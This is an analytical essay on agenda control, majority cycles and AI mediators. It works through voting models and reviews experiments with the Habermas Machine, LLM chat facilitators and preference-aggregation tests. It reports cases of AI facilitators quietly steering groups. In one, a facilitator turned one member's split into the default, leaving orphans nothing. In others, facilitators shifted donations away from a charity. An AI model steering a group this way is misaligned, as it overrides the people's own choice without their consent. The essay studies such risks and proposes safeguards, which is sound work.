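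In the three-member example, (1,1) covers (0,0) if neither figure can be negative, because B and C both prefer (1,1), and every budget that beats it, to (0,0). Foresight therefore prevents the convenor from getting (0,0) with such a list, but it can still get very close. Suppose it announces (0.2,0.1) first and (0,1.4) second. B can see that if (0.2,0.1) fails, A and C will choose (0,1.4) over (1,1). That would be worse for B, at a distance of 4.02 compared with 3.91, so B joins A in passing (0.2,0.1). A and B then vote down (0,1.4).

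A different kind of list removes even this limit. Suppose the members vote on the options one at a time and stop at the first that passes. The convenor lists (0,0), then (0,2.5), then (2,2), with (1,1) as the result if all three fail. Every member looks ahead perfectly, working backwards from the last vote. B and C would pass (2,2) if voting got that far. A and C prefer (0,2.5) to (2,2), so they would pass it in the second vote. A and B prefer (0,0) to (0,2.5), so they pass it in the first vote, and the group spends nothing.

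Earlier research had suggested that strategic voting greatly reduces an agenda setter's power, but it had assumed one special type of agenda. In *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987), Peter Ordeshook and Thomas Schwartz found that the setter has more influence when agendas can also take the other forms that parliamentary practice permits.

A mediator would probably draft each option after seeing how the previous vote went, rather than announce a fixed list. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models this kind of setter, who can adapt each proposal but can't commit to future ones. In the model, the number of rounds is limited and all the voters look ahead.

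Suppose the convenor has two rounds left and the budget is (1,1). If nothing passes now, the convenor will offer B roughly (1.09,0.27) in the last round, and A and B will pass it. C dislikes that budget, which is 3.73 from C's ideal point, but should vote for it if the convenor proposes it now. Once it has passed, the convenor will use the last round to offer A and C a budget near (0.10,0.38), which is very slightly better for C. If C votes no, the group ends up at (1.09,0.27) anyway. B and C would both do better by refusing every offer and keeping (1,1), but the convenor can always give one of them a reason to accept. They could stop the convenor completely if they could make a binding promise to each other. Ali and colleagues leave open how far organised voting blocs would reduce the convenor's power.

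Given enough rounds, this setter gets its favourite outcome, or something very close to it, whatever the initial status quo. Ali and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when the preferences are "manipulable", meaning that for every outcome except the setter's favourite, both the setter and a majority prefer some other outcome. The three-member example meets this condition because, until the convenor has its favourite, it can always propose something that both it and either B or C prefer.

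Manipulability is almost guaranteed when there are three or more issues and people judge outcomes by distance from their ideal points. With two issues, it fails if the setter's ideal point lies outside the area enclosed by the voters' ideal points. For example, a convenor who wanted (5,5) could move the members from (1,1) only to just short of (4,4). Such a setter can gain by adding a third issue to the package, even one where it is already content with the status quo. This is a reason to be careful about letting a mediator decide which issues to group together.

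Deadlines also affect how well a setter does. Ali and colleagues find that a setter does at least as well with several rounds and a known end as with a single round, and generally worst when the process has no fixed end. In a final round, the setter can make an offer that voters know it cannot revise. A group that fears endless discussion may want a deadline, but letting the mediator choose when to announce it could increase the mediator's power.

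### When a Condorcet winner exists

A Condorcet winner protects the members better than foresight does, but only if they get to vote on it. If it is the status quo, nothing can replace it. If members vote on a list of options in pairs, with each winner put against the next option, a Condorcet winner on the list wins in any order. If they instead consider the options one at a time and stop once a majority prefers one to all those remaining, sincere voters are certain to choose the Condorcet winner only if it is one of the last two on the list. Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2015) point this out in *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* and note that many European parliaments, including Germany's and France's, use the second method.

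A simpler way for a sole setter to avoid a Condorcet winner is never to propose it. In the parks example, 1 million beats every other figure, but the official gets 2 million by proposing only that. A rule that every option a member submits must go to a vote would prevent this, and the mediator could apply it without using judgement.

### What the setter has to know

These models assume that the setter knows everyone's preferences, which no real chair does, but people can exercise some agenda control with less than perfect knowledge. Charles Plott and Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that had to choose a fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier discussions had cut the possibilities from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly. The two men had a chance to shape the agenda, and that experience helped prompt their research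 in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). They concluded that, within some range of circumstances, a person who controls only the agenda appears able to control the group's decision, though they did not yet know the limits of that range.

*Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, by Fischbacher and Schudy, reports a laboratory experiment in which chairs arranged the order of proposals to suit themselves. Other members punished them only weakly, because chairs returned support more often than ordinary members did.

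With a fixed set of options, the calculation itself is easy. Bredereck and colleagues give fast methods for finding an order of votes that makes a chosen option win, if there is one, when the voters' full rankings are known and they vote sincerely. Often there isn't one. They tested 135 real sets of rankings and counted how many options, apart from the original winner, some order of votes could make win. These are the average shares:

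| Voting procedure | Three or four options | Five or more options |
|---|---|---|
| Each option faces the current winner | 0% | 3.5% |
| Options in turn, stopping at the first majority | 15.7% | 8.1% |

The zero means that all 108 cases with three or four options had a Condorcet winner, because under the procedure in the first row, every option in a top majority cycle can win in some order. This is good evidence that cycles are uncommon in short lists of ready-made options, and that reordering such a list usually achieves little. It is weaker evidence about a mediator that writes the options, because such a mediator could invent (0,2.5) as a step toward (0,0), which the setter in these tests could not do.

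An AI mediator that reads all the members' written views knows more about their preferences than most chairs do, but less than the models assume. A member may write at length about buses without revealing which of two unfamiliar packages they would prefer. The last step of the route to (0,0) depends on such a comparison. If B wants 1.3 million for buses rather than 1 million, B prefers (0,2.5) to (0,0), and the vote fails. The mediator must also judge whether members will look ahead to later votes, and members who suspect steering have a reason to misstate what they want.

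Such mistakes need not stop the convenor, though. After losing that vote, it could propose (0.5,0.2), which A and B would pass, and it would have learned something about B from the loss. A mediator can also ask members directly how they would choose between two drafts, which looks like an ordinary part of its job.

Incomplete information makes the general calculation much harder. Bredereck and colleagues prove that when voters' rankings have gaps, determining whether an option could win is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every large case. But the difficulty comes from long lists of options, and they show that the problem is manageable when there are only a few. A mediator working with a small group on a few drafts could therefore come close to meeting the knowledge condition, particularly if it can ask follow-up questions. With thousands of participants and many connected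 issues, it would have to guess at far more comparisons that nobody has written about.

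## Where an AI mediator holds agenda power, and what it has done with it

The convenor who took the committee to (0,0) chose every proposal, put them in order and decided when to stop. Most AI mediators that researchers have tested do only some of this. The best documented is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that writes a short statement on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, for a small group to endorse. Its makers named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with it that involved 5,734 people in the UK.

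### The Habermas Machine step by step

Participants work in groups of about five and never talk to each other directly. Each person first spends five minutes writing a paragraph that gives their opinion and reasons. A language model trained for the task reads these paragraphs and writes perhaps 32 candidate statements. A second model then uses each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the candidates.

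The system treats the predicted rankings as ballots and counts them by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares statements two at a time. It elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. If the statements form a cycle, it picks a winner by a fixed calculation based on the sizes of the majorities. Near copies of a statement don't split its support, so the model can't hurt a position's chances by writing several versions of it.

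The group sees only the statements selected by this simulated election. Participants rank them, and the Schulze method counts these real rankings too. Participants then write private critiques of the winner, the two models use the critiques to produce a revised set, and participants rank that set as well. Finally, they vote between the first winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

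Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the procedure again and ask how to make each part of it fair. Rules settle most of the steps, and the model settles the rest:

| Step | What the rules fix | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Organisers set it beforehand | Nothing |
| Opinions | Each participant writes one in private | Nothing |
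| Candidate statements | No exact duplicates | Which positions, compromises and wordings exist |
| Predicted rankings | Each participant has one equal ballot | What each person would prefer |
| Simulated election | Schulze method | Nothing |
| Participants' ranking | Schulze method | Nothing |
| Critiques | Each participant can write one in private | Nothing |
| Revised statements | Same selection process as before | How to respond to the critiques |
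| Last vote | First winner against revised winner | Nothing |
| Ending | After one round of critiques | Nothing |

If the organisers replaced both models with others that followed the same rules, different statements would reach a vote. The Habermas Machine therefore has some discretion, but much less than the convenor had. It can't change the order of the votes or add a round to get a different result.

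### Who decides which statements exist

The model has the most freedom when it writes the candidates. Tessler and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the original system had no special mechanism to make the candidates varied or representative, beyond avoiding exact duplicates. They would like the set of candidates to reflect the spread of opinion in the group, with individual candidates free to lean towards particular views. They suggest a way to measure this but consider it imperfect, since a good compromise may combine people's opinions in a way that none of them had thought of.

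A fair voting rule can't make up for a narrow set of drafts. Suppose the three committee members told such a system what they wanted for parks and buses, and it drafted only budgets that spent less than 2 million in total. No voting rule could then give them (2,2), or even let them keep (1,1). A member could ask for more spending in a critique, but the model would still determine whether any new draft included it.

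The last vote wouldn't help either, because the two statements come from the same model and participants can't reject both. This hardly matters in an experiment where nothing follows from the result, but it would matter if the statement became policy. Tessler and colleagues intend the system's output as a proposal that people can approve or reject, so a binding version would need a final vote that includes the status quo.

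Predicting the rankings also involves discretion, but predictions, unlike drafts, can be right or wrong. Participants' own rankings show whether the model predicted their preferences correctly, but only for the statements that survived the simulated election. If the model wrongly predicts that people will dislike a statement, they may never see it, and nobody will discover the mistake. Tessler and colleagues worry that such mistakes could disproportionately affect people who express themselves less clearly or don't write in standard English. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions.

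### What the statements did to opinion

Tessler and colleagues compared the Habermas Machine with human mediators in 75 groups. In each group, a sixth participant acted as the mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, and the comparison left out the critique stage. In other groups that did go through that stage, participants chose the revised statement over the first one 64% to 68% of the time.

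Opinions within groups also moved closer together. The larger side's lead on an issue grew by about eight percentage points on average. It didn't grow in groups that only read and rated each other's opinions, so reading other people's views can't explain the change. Human mediators may have a similar effect, since opinions also converged in the rounds where the human's statement won.

The revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than their share of the group. Minorities made up 29% of the groups that disagreed, on average, and the first statements gave their views a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, this rose to 0.36. Tessler and colleagues think that the first statement tends to favour the majority, which leads the minority to write critiques that the model then takes into account. A group might approve of this, and participants did tend to prefer the revised statements.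 But the amount of extra weight was a result of the drafting process, and nobody had decided on it beforehand.

Tessler and colleagues also looked for signs that the machine was steering people. Steering should have made groups move further to one side when their statements leaned further that way, but the researchers found no significant relationship between the two. The test measures only how much people agree or disagree with the question, so it would miss a bias towards adding other commitments, such as more civics lessons in a statement about the voting age.

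### Steering without a vote

An AI facilitator in a live group chat works under fewer rules. It reads the conversation and decides when to speak, whom to address and which suggestions to repeat, though it may have no formal power over the result.

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, tested such facilitators in November 2025. Groups of three discussed how to divide a donation among three charities, with $7,200 of real money at stake across the experiments. They had five minutes to talk by text in each of three rounds. Each member then entered their own preferred split, and the group's allocation was the average of these splits.

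The first study had 204 participants and compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, all with the same short instruction to help the group agree on a split. The second had 675 participants and used only Gemini. One version summarised the discussion. Another looked for specific problems, such as one person staying silent or the group agreeing before anyone had given a reason. Every group also had a round with no facilitator. These are the results of the second study:

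| Average result | No facilitator | Summarising | Problem-spotting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in consensus score (0 to 100) | 7.1 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Change in the share for the Global Fund for Women | (baseline) | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |
| Members' messages per round | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| "I felt heard" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The differences in consensus were not statistically significant, but there was little room for improvement because the median group without a facilitator already scored 100 after talking. Participants also all had the same information about the charities and knew that groups in closer agreement would have more influence over the final donation. The study is therefore weak evidence that facilitators can't help groups agree, particularly groups with serious conflicts.

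The change in which charities got the money is more worrying. Parisi and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, and they made 18 comparisons (nine charities under each of two facilitators), so one or two differences could have arisen by chance. But both facilitators moved money away from the Global Fund for Women, and both shifts had p-values below 0.001, small enough to be convincing even with that many comparisons.

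The summarising facilitator had instructions not to suggest allocations or introduce ideas of its own. Parisi and colleagues think facilitators shifted the allocations largely by repeating what members had proposed. When a facilitator restated an unusual split, that split could become everyone else's starting point.

A conversation from the first study shows how this can happen. One member wanted to give 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to housing for orphans. Another had split everything between the animal charities but was willing to change. Gemini restated both splits, and the first member said that 50% for each animal charity would be fine too. Gemini then asked whether the group would accept that split, with nothing for the orphans, or whether anyone wanted to argue for giving them a token amount. The group gave the orphans nothing.

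Gemini turned that split, which one member had suggested, into the default. Anyone could have entered a different one afterwards, but someone who still wanted to give the orphans 20% would have had to argue for it. If the facilitator had to list every proposed split without asking about any one of them, it could not single one out as the default. Nobody has tested whether such a rule would also remove the shift in donations.

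Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made sure everyone was heard. But messages were no more evenly spread among members than before, and ratings for feeling heard were no higher. A group's satisfaction with its mediator is therefore a poor test of whether the mediator is steering the group.

### Letting the model choose how to count

The Habermas Machine's designers chose its method for combining preferences. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) examined what happens when a model makes that choice. The choice concerns how to combine people's preferences, not which options they consider, so it isn't strictly a choice about the agenda. But where a model recommends an option and nobody votes, the choice of method can decide the result.

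Du gave models the ratings of two users who had to agree on one of five options. In this example from the study, a higher number means that a user likes the option more:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second user | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum of ratings | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower of the two ratings | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

One common rule picks the option with the highest total rating, which is C, even though the first user rated it 1 out of 10. Another, called least misery, takes the lower of the two users' ratings for each option and picks the option where that rating is highest, which is D. Both rules are reasonable, and the ratings alone don't determine which one the users should adopt.

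Du tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus on 1,200 sets of ratings where the two rules disagree. Half the sets used invented ratings, and half used real people's film ratings. On a sample of 250 sets, Du told the models which rule to apply, and they found the right option in all 1,500 trials, so they can follow either rule without difficulty.

When the users told a model to choose a reasonable method itself, it always recommended an option, but the models differed in which one. In the example above, GPT and Qwen recommended C and Claude recommended D. The next table gives the share of recommendations that matched the highest-sum rule. Nearly all the other recommendations matched the least-misery rule.

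| Model | Invented ratings, nobody told to choose the method | Invented ratings, model told to choose | Film ratings, nobody told to choose the method | Film ratings, model told to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

This is close to a direct test of swapping one mediator for another. All three models gave the same answer when the rule was fixed. When the method was left open, users' results depended on which company's model they had, and no model always followed a single method.

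The same model could also give different recommendations for the same ratings. Du sent the same prompt twice for each of 250 sets of ratings, and the recommendation changed in 8.0% of cases for GPT, 10.0% for Qwen and 20.4% for Claude. The prompts in this test didn't specify who should choose the method, so the figures don't directly measure how consistent a model is when users tell it to choose. Presenting the same ratings as a choice of restaurant or a travel plan changed about 15% of GPT's answers and between 14% and 18% of Qwen's, more than repeating the prompt did.

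These results count against the coherence argument's premise that an AI mediator can apply the same standard to every proposal. The models did so when they had a stated rule, but without one they sometimes treated the same case differently on a second reading. An operator might make the answers more repeatable by reducing the randomness in the model's text generation, but this wouldn't show that the model's standard was good.

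Du also tried telling the models that the users wanted to decide for themselves how to trade off their preferences. When the rules disagreed, the models then almost never recommended an option. They explained which option each rule would select and asked the users to choose. When both users had the same favourite, the models usually still recommended it. A mediator can therefore recognise a choice that needs making and leave it to the group, at least in a simple case with two people and numerical ratings.

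The models disagreed more about when to ask the group. When users had different favourites but the two rules picked the same option, Claude recommended an option 65.3% of the time, Qwen 20.3% and GPT 1.0%. A mediator told to consult the group about important choices therefore still has to judge which choices are important.

### More facts and the same decision

A mediator may also influence a group by drawing out information. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) studied this with 281 groups of five decision makers. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event, and each member received only some of the 30 facts about the cities. The full set of facts favoured Eldoron, but each member's share favoured Myloria. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because a group can find the best option only by pooling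 what its members know.

Some groups had no help, others saw a single message encouraging them to share information, and others had a facilitator, either a human or GPT-4o. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. Neither facilitator had any of the facts. Both were told to make sure everyone contributed and to keep track of the pros and cons.

GPT-4o did get more facts into the discussion, often by asking a quiet member by name. Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups with no help. Every member contributed something new in 61% of the groups with GPT-4o, compared with 39% of the groups with no help.

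The extra facts didn't lead to better decisions. Only 23% of the groups with GPT-4o chose Eldoron, the best city, compared with 31% of the groups with no help, a difference that could be due to chance. If the groups with GPT-4o had decided by counting the positive and negative facts they had mentioned, 63% would have chosen Eldoron. Many groups had enough information to identify the best city but chose Myloria.

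Giving the facilitator more control over the conversation might have changed this, as might a rule that the group must, for example, fill in a table of pros and cons for every city before deciding. The experiment tested neither. A mediator's ability to gather everyone's contributions is an advantage in the coherence argument, but the experiment suggests that this ability doesn't guarantee that a group will use those contributions well.

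### The advantage of speaking last

In this research, the mediator with the most power over its group's result writes the final text without a vote. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), AI representatives each interviewed the person they represented, and then five of them discussed how to divide a budget among four priorities. A separate AI system called the Policy Writer drafted a budget after each round of discussion, and nobody voted on the final version. It was instructed to reflect what the representatives had said and to make "real changes" between drafts unless they clearly favoured the current one.

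The representatives spoke in a random order that stayed the same throughout a discussion. Anthis and colleagues measured a person's influence as the overlap between the final budget and the one that person had wanted beforehand. If someone wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10% for the four priorities and the group settled on 30, 30, 20 and 20%, the overlap would be 90 points. Anthis and colleagues simulated the people in these experiments, which allowed them to run nearly 6,000 discussions.

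Representatives who spoke later had more influence, including in another 6,000 discussions where all the representatives were Gemini models. In those discussions, the average overlap rose from 73.94 points for people whose representative spoke first to 75.69 for those whose representative spoke last, or 0.44 points per position.

The gap between speaking first and last is small but not trivial. People's overlap with their own group's budget was only 6.22 points higher than their overlap with budgets from groups they weren't in, and the gap is more than a quarter of that. The reason may be that the last speaker's message is the most recent one when the Policy Writer starts drafting, but the experiment didn't test this.

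Speaking order mattered here even though there were no votes. A mediator that can decide who speaks last could therefore favour someone without excluding anyone or changing what anyone said. Rotating the order between rounds is a remedy that requires no judgement from the mediator.

Anthis and colleagues also ran a version in which the representatives wrote a set of rules instead of a budget, and the Policy Writer could end the discussion. This mediator had nearly full agenda control, but the representatives already agreed, so it ended the discussion at the earliest opportunity every time.

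Another experiment compared three ways of making a budget, with 746 human participants. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they took part in the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an AI system represented them, and 6.1 when a single AI system interviewed them and then worked out the budget alone. People seem to value a discussion in which someone speaks for them. The experiment doesn't test agenda control, though, because the Policy Writer wrote the final budget in all three cases.

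### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments took a task where majority rule was known to cycle and compared a mediator that controlled the agenda with one that followed fixed rules. They show some drawbacks of discretion, but not whether it makes decisions more stable or coherent than fixed rules would.

The charity task is closest in form to the example of three groups sharing out a fixed sum, because its members could easily cycle if they voted by majority. Parisi and colleagues avoided cycling by averaging the members' choices, which always gives exactly one result. Du's cases had only two users, who can't form a majority cycle because each change would need both of them to agree. In the hidden-profile experiment, Myloria began as the Condorcet winner because the initial facts gave every member reason to favour it.

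A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could assign three people the ideal points of A, B and C, and pay each according to how close the final budget is to their own point. In some groups, an AI mediator would be free to choose the proposals and end the voting. In others, the same model would draft whatever members asked for, under the germaneness rule and a fixed deadline. A third set of groups would have the drafting help but no limits on proposals, to test whether votes cycle among budgets when new drafts take members no effort.

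The researchers would need to compare how much the members earned as well as how often each group reached a decision, because a mediator that can end the voting can always produce a decision. They would also need to repeat the test with different models to see whether the budget changed. The coherence argument would gain support if groups whose mediator controlled the agenda consistently reached budgets that paid their members more than those reached under the rules, whichever model was the mediator.

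## Whether cycles return when the mediator only follows rules

Suppose the organisers of a deliberation take away the AI mediator's discretion. Anyone may submit a draft, the system lists every draft, the members rank them, and a fixed formula counts the rankings. The members' preferences may still contain a majority cycle, because removing the mediator's discretion doesn't change what the members want. How much this matters depends on how often cycles occur and how the formula handles them.

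### Cycles among drafts

If three voters each rank three options at random, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. Each voter has six possible rankings, which makes 216 combinations. A cycle occurs only when the voters hold the three rankings from Condorcet's example, one each, or the reverse of those three. There are six ways to assign each set to the voters, so 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle.

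The Habermas Machine writes perhaps 32 drafts for each question, and 30 of those can be split into ten separate groups of three. If three voters ranked the drafts at random, each group would have a 1 in 18 chance of cycling, so the chance of at least one cycle among the ten groups would be 1 − (17/18)^10, or about 44%. The chance of a cycle among all 32 drafts would be much higher, because they contain 4,960 groups of three, and on average about 276 of those would cycle.

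*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that when three or more people rank responses written by language models, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. This holds for random rankings, and also when some responses are more popular than others, provided that their popularity stays within fixed limits.

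Many of these cycles would do no harm, because a cycle causes trouble only when it includes the options at the top. In an example from Liu and colleagues, 51% of people prefer the first response to the second, 51% prefer the second to the third, and 54% prefer the third to the first. But a fourth response beats each of them, with 53%, 52% and 51%, which makes it the Condorcet winner. A group that adopts it does not need to rank the other three.

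A better measure of the problem is therefore the chance that a list has no Condorcet winner. For three voters with random rankings, let p(n) be the chance that a list of n options has one. Then p(2) = 1, and for longer lists

p(n) = (1 − 1/(2n)) × p(n−1) + 1/n².

This puts the probability of a Condorcet winner at 17/18 for three options, 68% for ten and 43% for 32. A list of 32 drafts would almost certainly contain cycles, but it would still have a Condorcet winner nearly half the time.

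The chance of a Condorcet winner keeps falling as the number of options grows. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, worked out how fast, which had been an open problem for around fifty years. When the list of options is long, quadrupling it roughly halves the chance with three voters, and making it eight times as long cuts the chance to about a quarter with five voters.

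A mediator's real list of options is longer still, since it could write almost anything. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) treats every possible text up to some maximum length as an option. If people ranked all those texts at random, there would almost certainly be no Condorcet winner. There would always be a smallest set of texts that each beat every text outside the set, but it might contain nearly everything, as it does for the three-member committee's budgets, where, by the chaos theorems, virtually every budget is in one cycle.

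*Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (2024) shows that, however many options there are, some group of at most six exists such that no majority prefers any option outside the group to every option in it. A mediator that could find such a group of drafts could offer it as a shortlist. The members would still have to choose from the shortlist, and the mediator would need to know a good deal about their preferences to find those drafts.

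### Why random rankings mislead

These calculations treat drafts as if they had no content. Sauermann uses the example of friends choosing a holiday rental. Someone who likes the beach will tend to rank all the beach houses high, and some houses are better than others, so the friends usually find one that suits them. The same should be true of drafts. A member who wants more money for buses will tend to prefer every draft that provides it. The model with unequal popularity also leaves this out, because in that model someone who likes one draft is no more likely than anyone else to like a similar one.

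Patterns in people's preferences can also make a Condorcet winner less likely. Sauermann showed this, disproving Gehrlein's argument that a winner is least likely when preferences are evenly balanced, as with random rankings. For example, three people might be choosing a month for an annual event. Each becomes free in some month, with all twelve equally likely, and wants the event as soon as possible after that. They therefore all rank the months in calendar order, starting from the month they become free. Sauermann's formula for three voters and n options puts the chance of a Condorcet winner at (3n − 2)/n², which is 24% for twelve months. With random rankings it would be 63%. Dividing a fixed sum of money also produces cycles, even though people's preferences are far from random.

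Duncan Black identified the helpful pattern, called single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed along a line so that each voter likes them less the further they are from that voter's favourite, in either direction. With three options, at least one must be nobody's last choice, and that option goes in the middle. In Condorcet's example, every option is somebody's last choice, so no arrangement works.

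### Tullock's question

Economists and political scientists were arguing about how common cycles are long before AI mediators existed. In 1981 the economist Gordon Tullock asked, "Why so much stability?" LegBranch's *Things Institutionalists Know that You Should* (2011) quotes his complaint that theory and reality seemed to be "in sharp conflict". Theory predicted endless cycling, but legislatures passed laws without much delay and left them alone for years.

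Tullock thought vote trading explained why legislative choices are stable. Shepsle and Weingast (1981), in *Structure-induced equilibrium and legislative choice*, replied that trading and bargaining were "red herrings", because nothing enforces such deals. They attributed stability to the rules that restrict what legislators can propose and exchange.

A third possible answer is that preferences seldom cycle in the first place. *Why the Political World is Flat* (McMurray 2019) cites research in which a single left–right dimension correctly predicts almost 90% of votes in the U.S. House and Senate. McMurray attributes this to the same beliefs bearing on many issues. For example, someone who thinks government spending can end a recession probably thinks lower interest rates can too. Votes in Congress are inconclusive evidence, because agenda rules help determine which votes take place. But McMurray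 also cites a finding that one dimension explains 80% of ordinary voters' opinions, which agenda rules don't filter.

In 1982, the political scientist William Riker argued the opposite, that cycles were everywhere and made democratic decisions arbitrary. His historical cases included the events that led to the American Civil War. Gerry Mackie reexamined these cases in 2003 and argued that Riker had misread what the people involved wanted. Other researchers have found evidence of a real cycle in the French National Assembly's handling of an electoral reform in 1951.

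Spending on local projects ought to be especially prone to cycling, because it divides up money. Thomas Stratmann studied federal grants to congressional districts from 1985 to 1990 and found that the same districts tended to win or lose throughout. If majorities had kept replacing one another, different districts would have gained each year and the totals would have evened out.

### Counting cycles in real votes

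Ranked ballots provide more direct evidence, because they show whether a Condorcet winner exists even when the official count ignores it. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, examined four large collections:

| Collection | Number of votes held | Average options | Average voters | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian elections | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 100% |
| U.S. ranked-choice elections | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 99.6% |
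| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 98.7% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 9 | 33 | 73.6% |

The averages for the online polls cover only those with a Condorcet winner.

National elections look much like the first three rows. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) used surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, in which more than 424,000 people rated up to nine parties or candidates. No cycle prevented a Condorcet winner in the 212 parliamentary elections. A cycle did in one of the 41 presidential elections (Peru in 2011), but it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented voters. They also looked for cycles below the winner and found five among roughly 8,000 groups of three parties or candidates.

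The Dutch election of 2017 shows why cycles are rare even when the results are close. In the survey, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the Green Left by 376 to 368. D66 also narrowly beat the Green Left, so reversing the first two results would have made a cycle. Voters who would push both results in that direction rank the Green Left first, the VVD second and D66 last. Only 50 of the 938 respondents had this ranking, because it requires disliking the party in the middle more than the parties on either side of it.

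In about half of these countries' elections, Barbaro and Kurella needed three dimensions to describe people's ratings, and in another third they needed two. Plott's condition would almost certainly fail in such a space. But the voters were comparing only a few parties, and it is much easier for one party to beat eight others than for one point to beat every other point in the space.

Small groups are less likely to have a Condorcet winner, and many AI mediators work with small groups. Over a quarter of the online polls had no Condorcet winner, though some of these must have had ties, which are common when few people vote. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* reports an analysis by Andrew Myers, who runs the polling service. Among non-political polls, 83% of those with at least 10 votes had a Condorcet winner, compared with 98.8% of those with at least 300.

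*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) makes it possible to separate ties from cycles. It uses rankings of options as varied as cities and Tour de France riders, cut down to samples of 30 voters and 15 options. One option beat all the others in 86% of the samples, and in another 8% some option was unbeaten but tied with at least one rival. The remaining 6% or so had a cycle at the top. For rankings of cities, the corresponding figures were 37% and 28%, which leaves 35% with a cycle at the top. Cities differ in many ways, such as cost, climate and jobs, and people weigh those differently.

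An organiser who puts a short list to thousands of people can therefore expect cycles at the top to be very rare. With a small group and a dozen or more drafts, cycles may turn up fairly often, especially if the drafts differ in as many ways as cities do. This is an extrapolation, because none of these collections consists of rival drafts from an AI mediator. Drafts of a single statement may also resemble each other more than cities or parties do. If so, cycles could be frequent, because small changes of wording would decide each comparison, but it would matter less which draft won.

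### Committees with no stable point

A committee can keep inventing options, unlike voters in an election, who choose from a fixed list. Fiorina and Plott's 1978 experiment came closer to the committee case. Groups of five chose a point in a two-dimensional space, and each person earned more money the closer the result was to their own ideal point. Members took turns proposing changes, and the meeting ended when a majority voted to adjourn. One series of meetings had a stable point. For another series, the researchers removed the stable point by moving one person's ideal point slightly. The results in the second series were only a little more scattered, and they still fell near the middle.

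Richard McKelvey and Peter Ordeshook in 1984, and Rick Wilson in 1986, also ran experiments on committees with no stable point and saw no chaos. In 2006 William Bianco and colleagues re-examined most of the existing experiments and found that over 90% of outcomes lay in the uncovered set. An option is in this set if no other option both beats it and beats everything it beats.

Nearly all these committees made a single decision. A group that decides once can't show whether it would have changed its mind. An experiment in Cologne in 2012 and 2013 therefore had 48 committees of five make 20 decisions each. In every round, a computer picked a member at random, who could keep the current point or propose one alternative for a majority vote. Members could see what each point would pay everyone, but they couldn't talk. Half the committees had a stable point and half did not. Separately, the researchers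 varied how far apart the members' ideal points were. The table shows how far the decision moved in an average round, on a map measuring 200 by 150:

| | Stable point | No stable point |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal points close together | 6.0 | 9.4 |
| Ideal points far apart | 24.9 | 27.5 |

Removing the stable point made little difference. The gap in the first row is borderline statistically significant, and the gap in the second could easily be due to chance. Conflict between members mattered much more. Committees with a stable point chose it in only 90 of 480 rounds, and most of those that reached it later moved away from it.

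Fairness seems to be part of the reason. In a quarter of all rounds, the proposer suggested a point that paid them less than the current one. Members were also more likely to support a proposal if it helped whoever was worst off.

The experiment is a problem for both sides of the argument about mediators. Decisions stayed fairly central even though proposers were chosen by lot and nobody controlled the agenda, which counts against the fear that a group without a stable point will wander widely. But the experiment also suggests that an equilibrium may constrain a group less than Shepsle's model implies, at least when members care about more than their own payoff. Committees with sharp conflicts never really settled, whether or not they had a stable point.

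### What talking does to preferences

Members in the Cologne experiment couldn't discuss anything, and discussion might itself prevent cycles. John Dryzek and Christian List argued in 2003 that deliberation can do this even if people still disagree about what to do. It may be enough for them to agree on what the issue is. For example, if everyone comes to see a decision as a trade-off between cost and quality, they can order the options from cheapest to best, and their preferences are then likely to be single-peaked.

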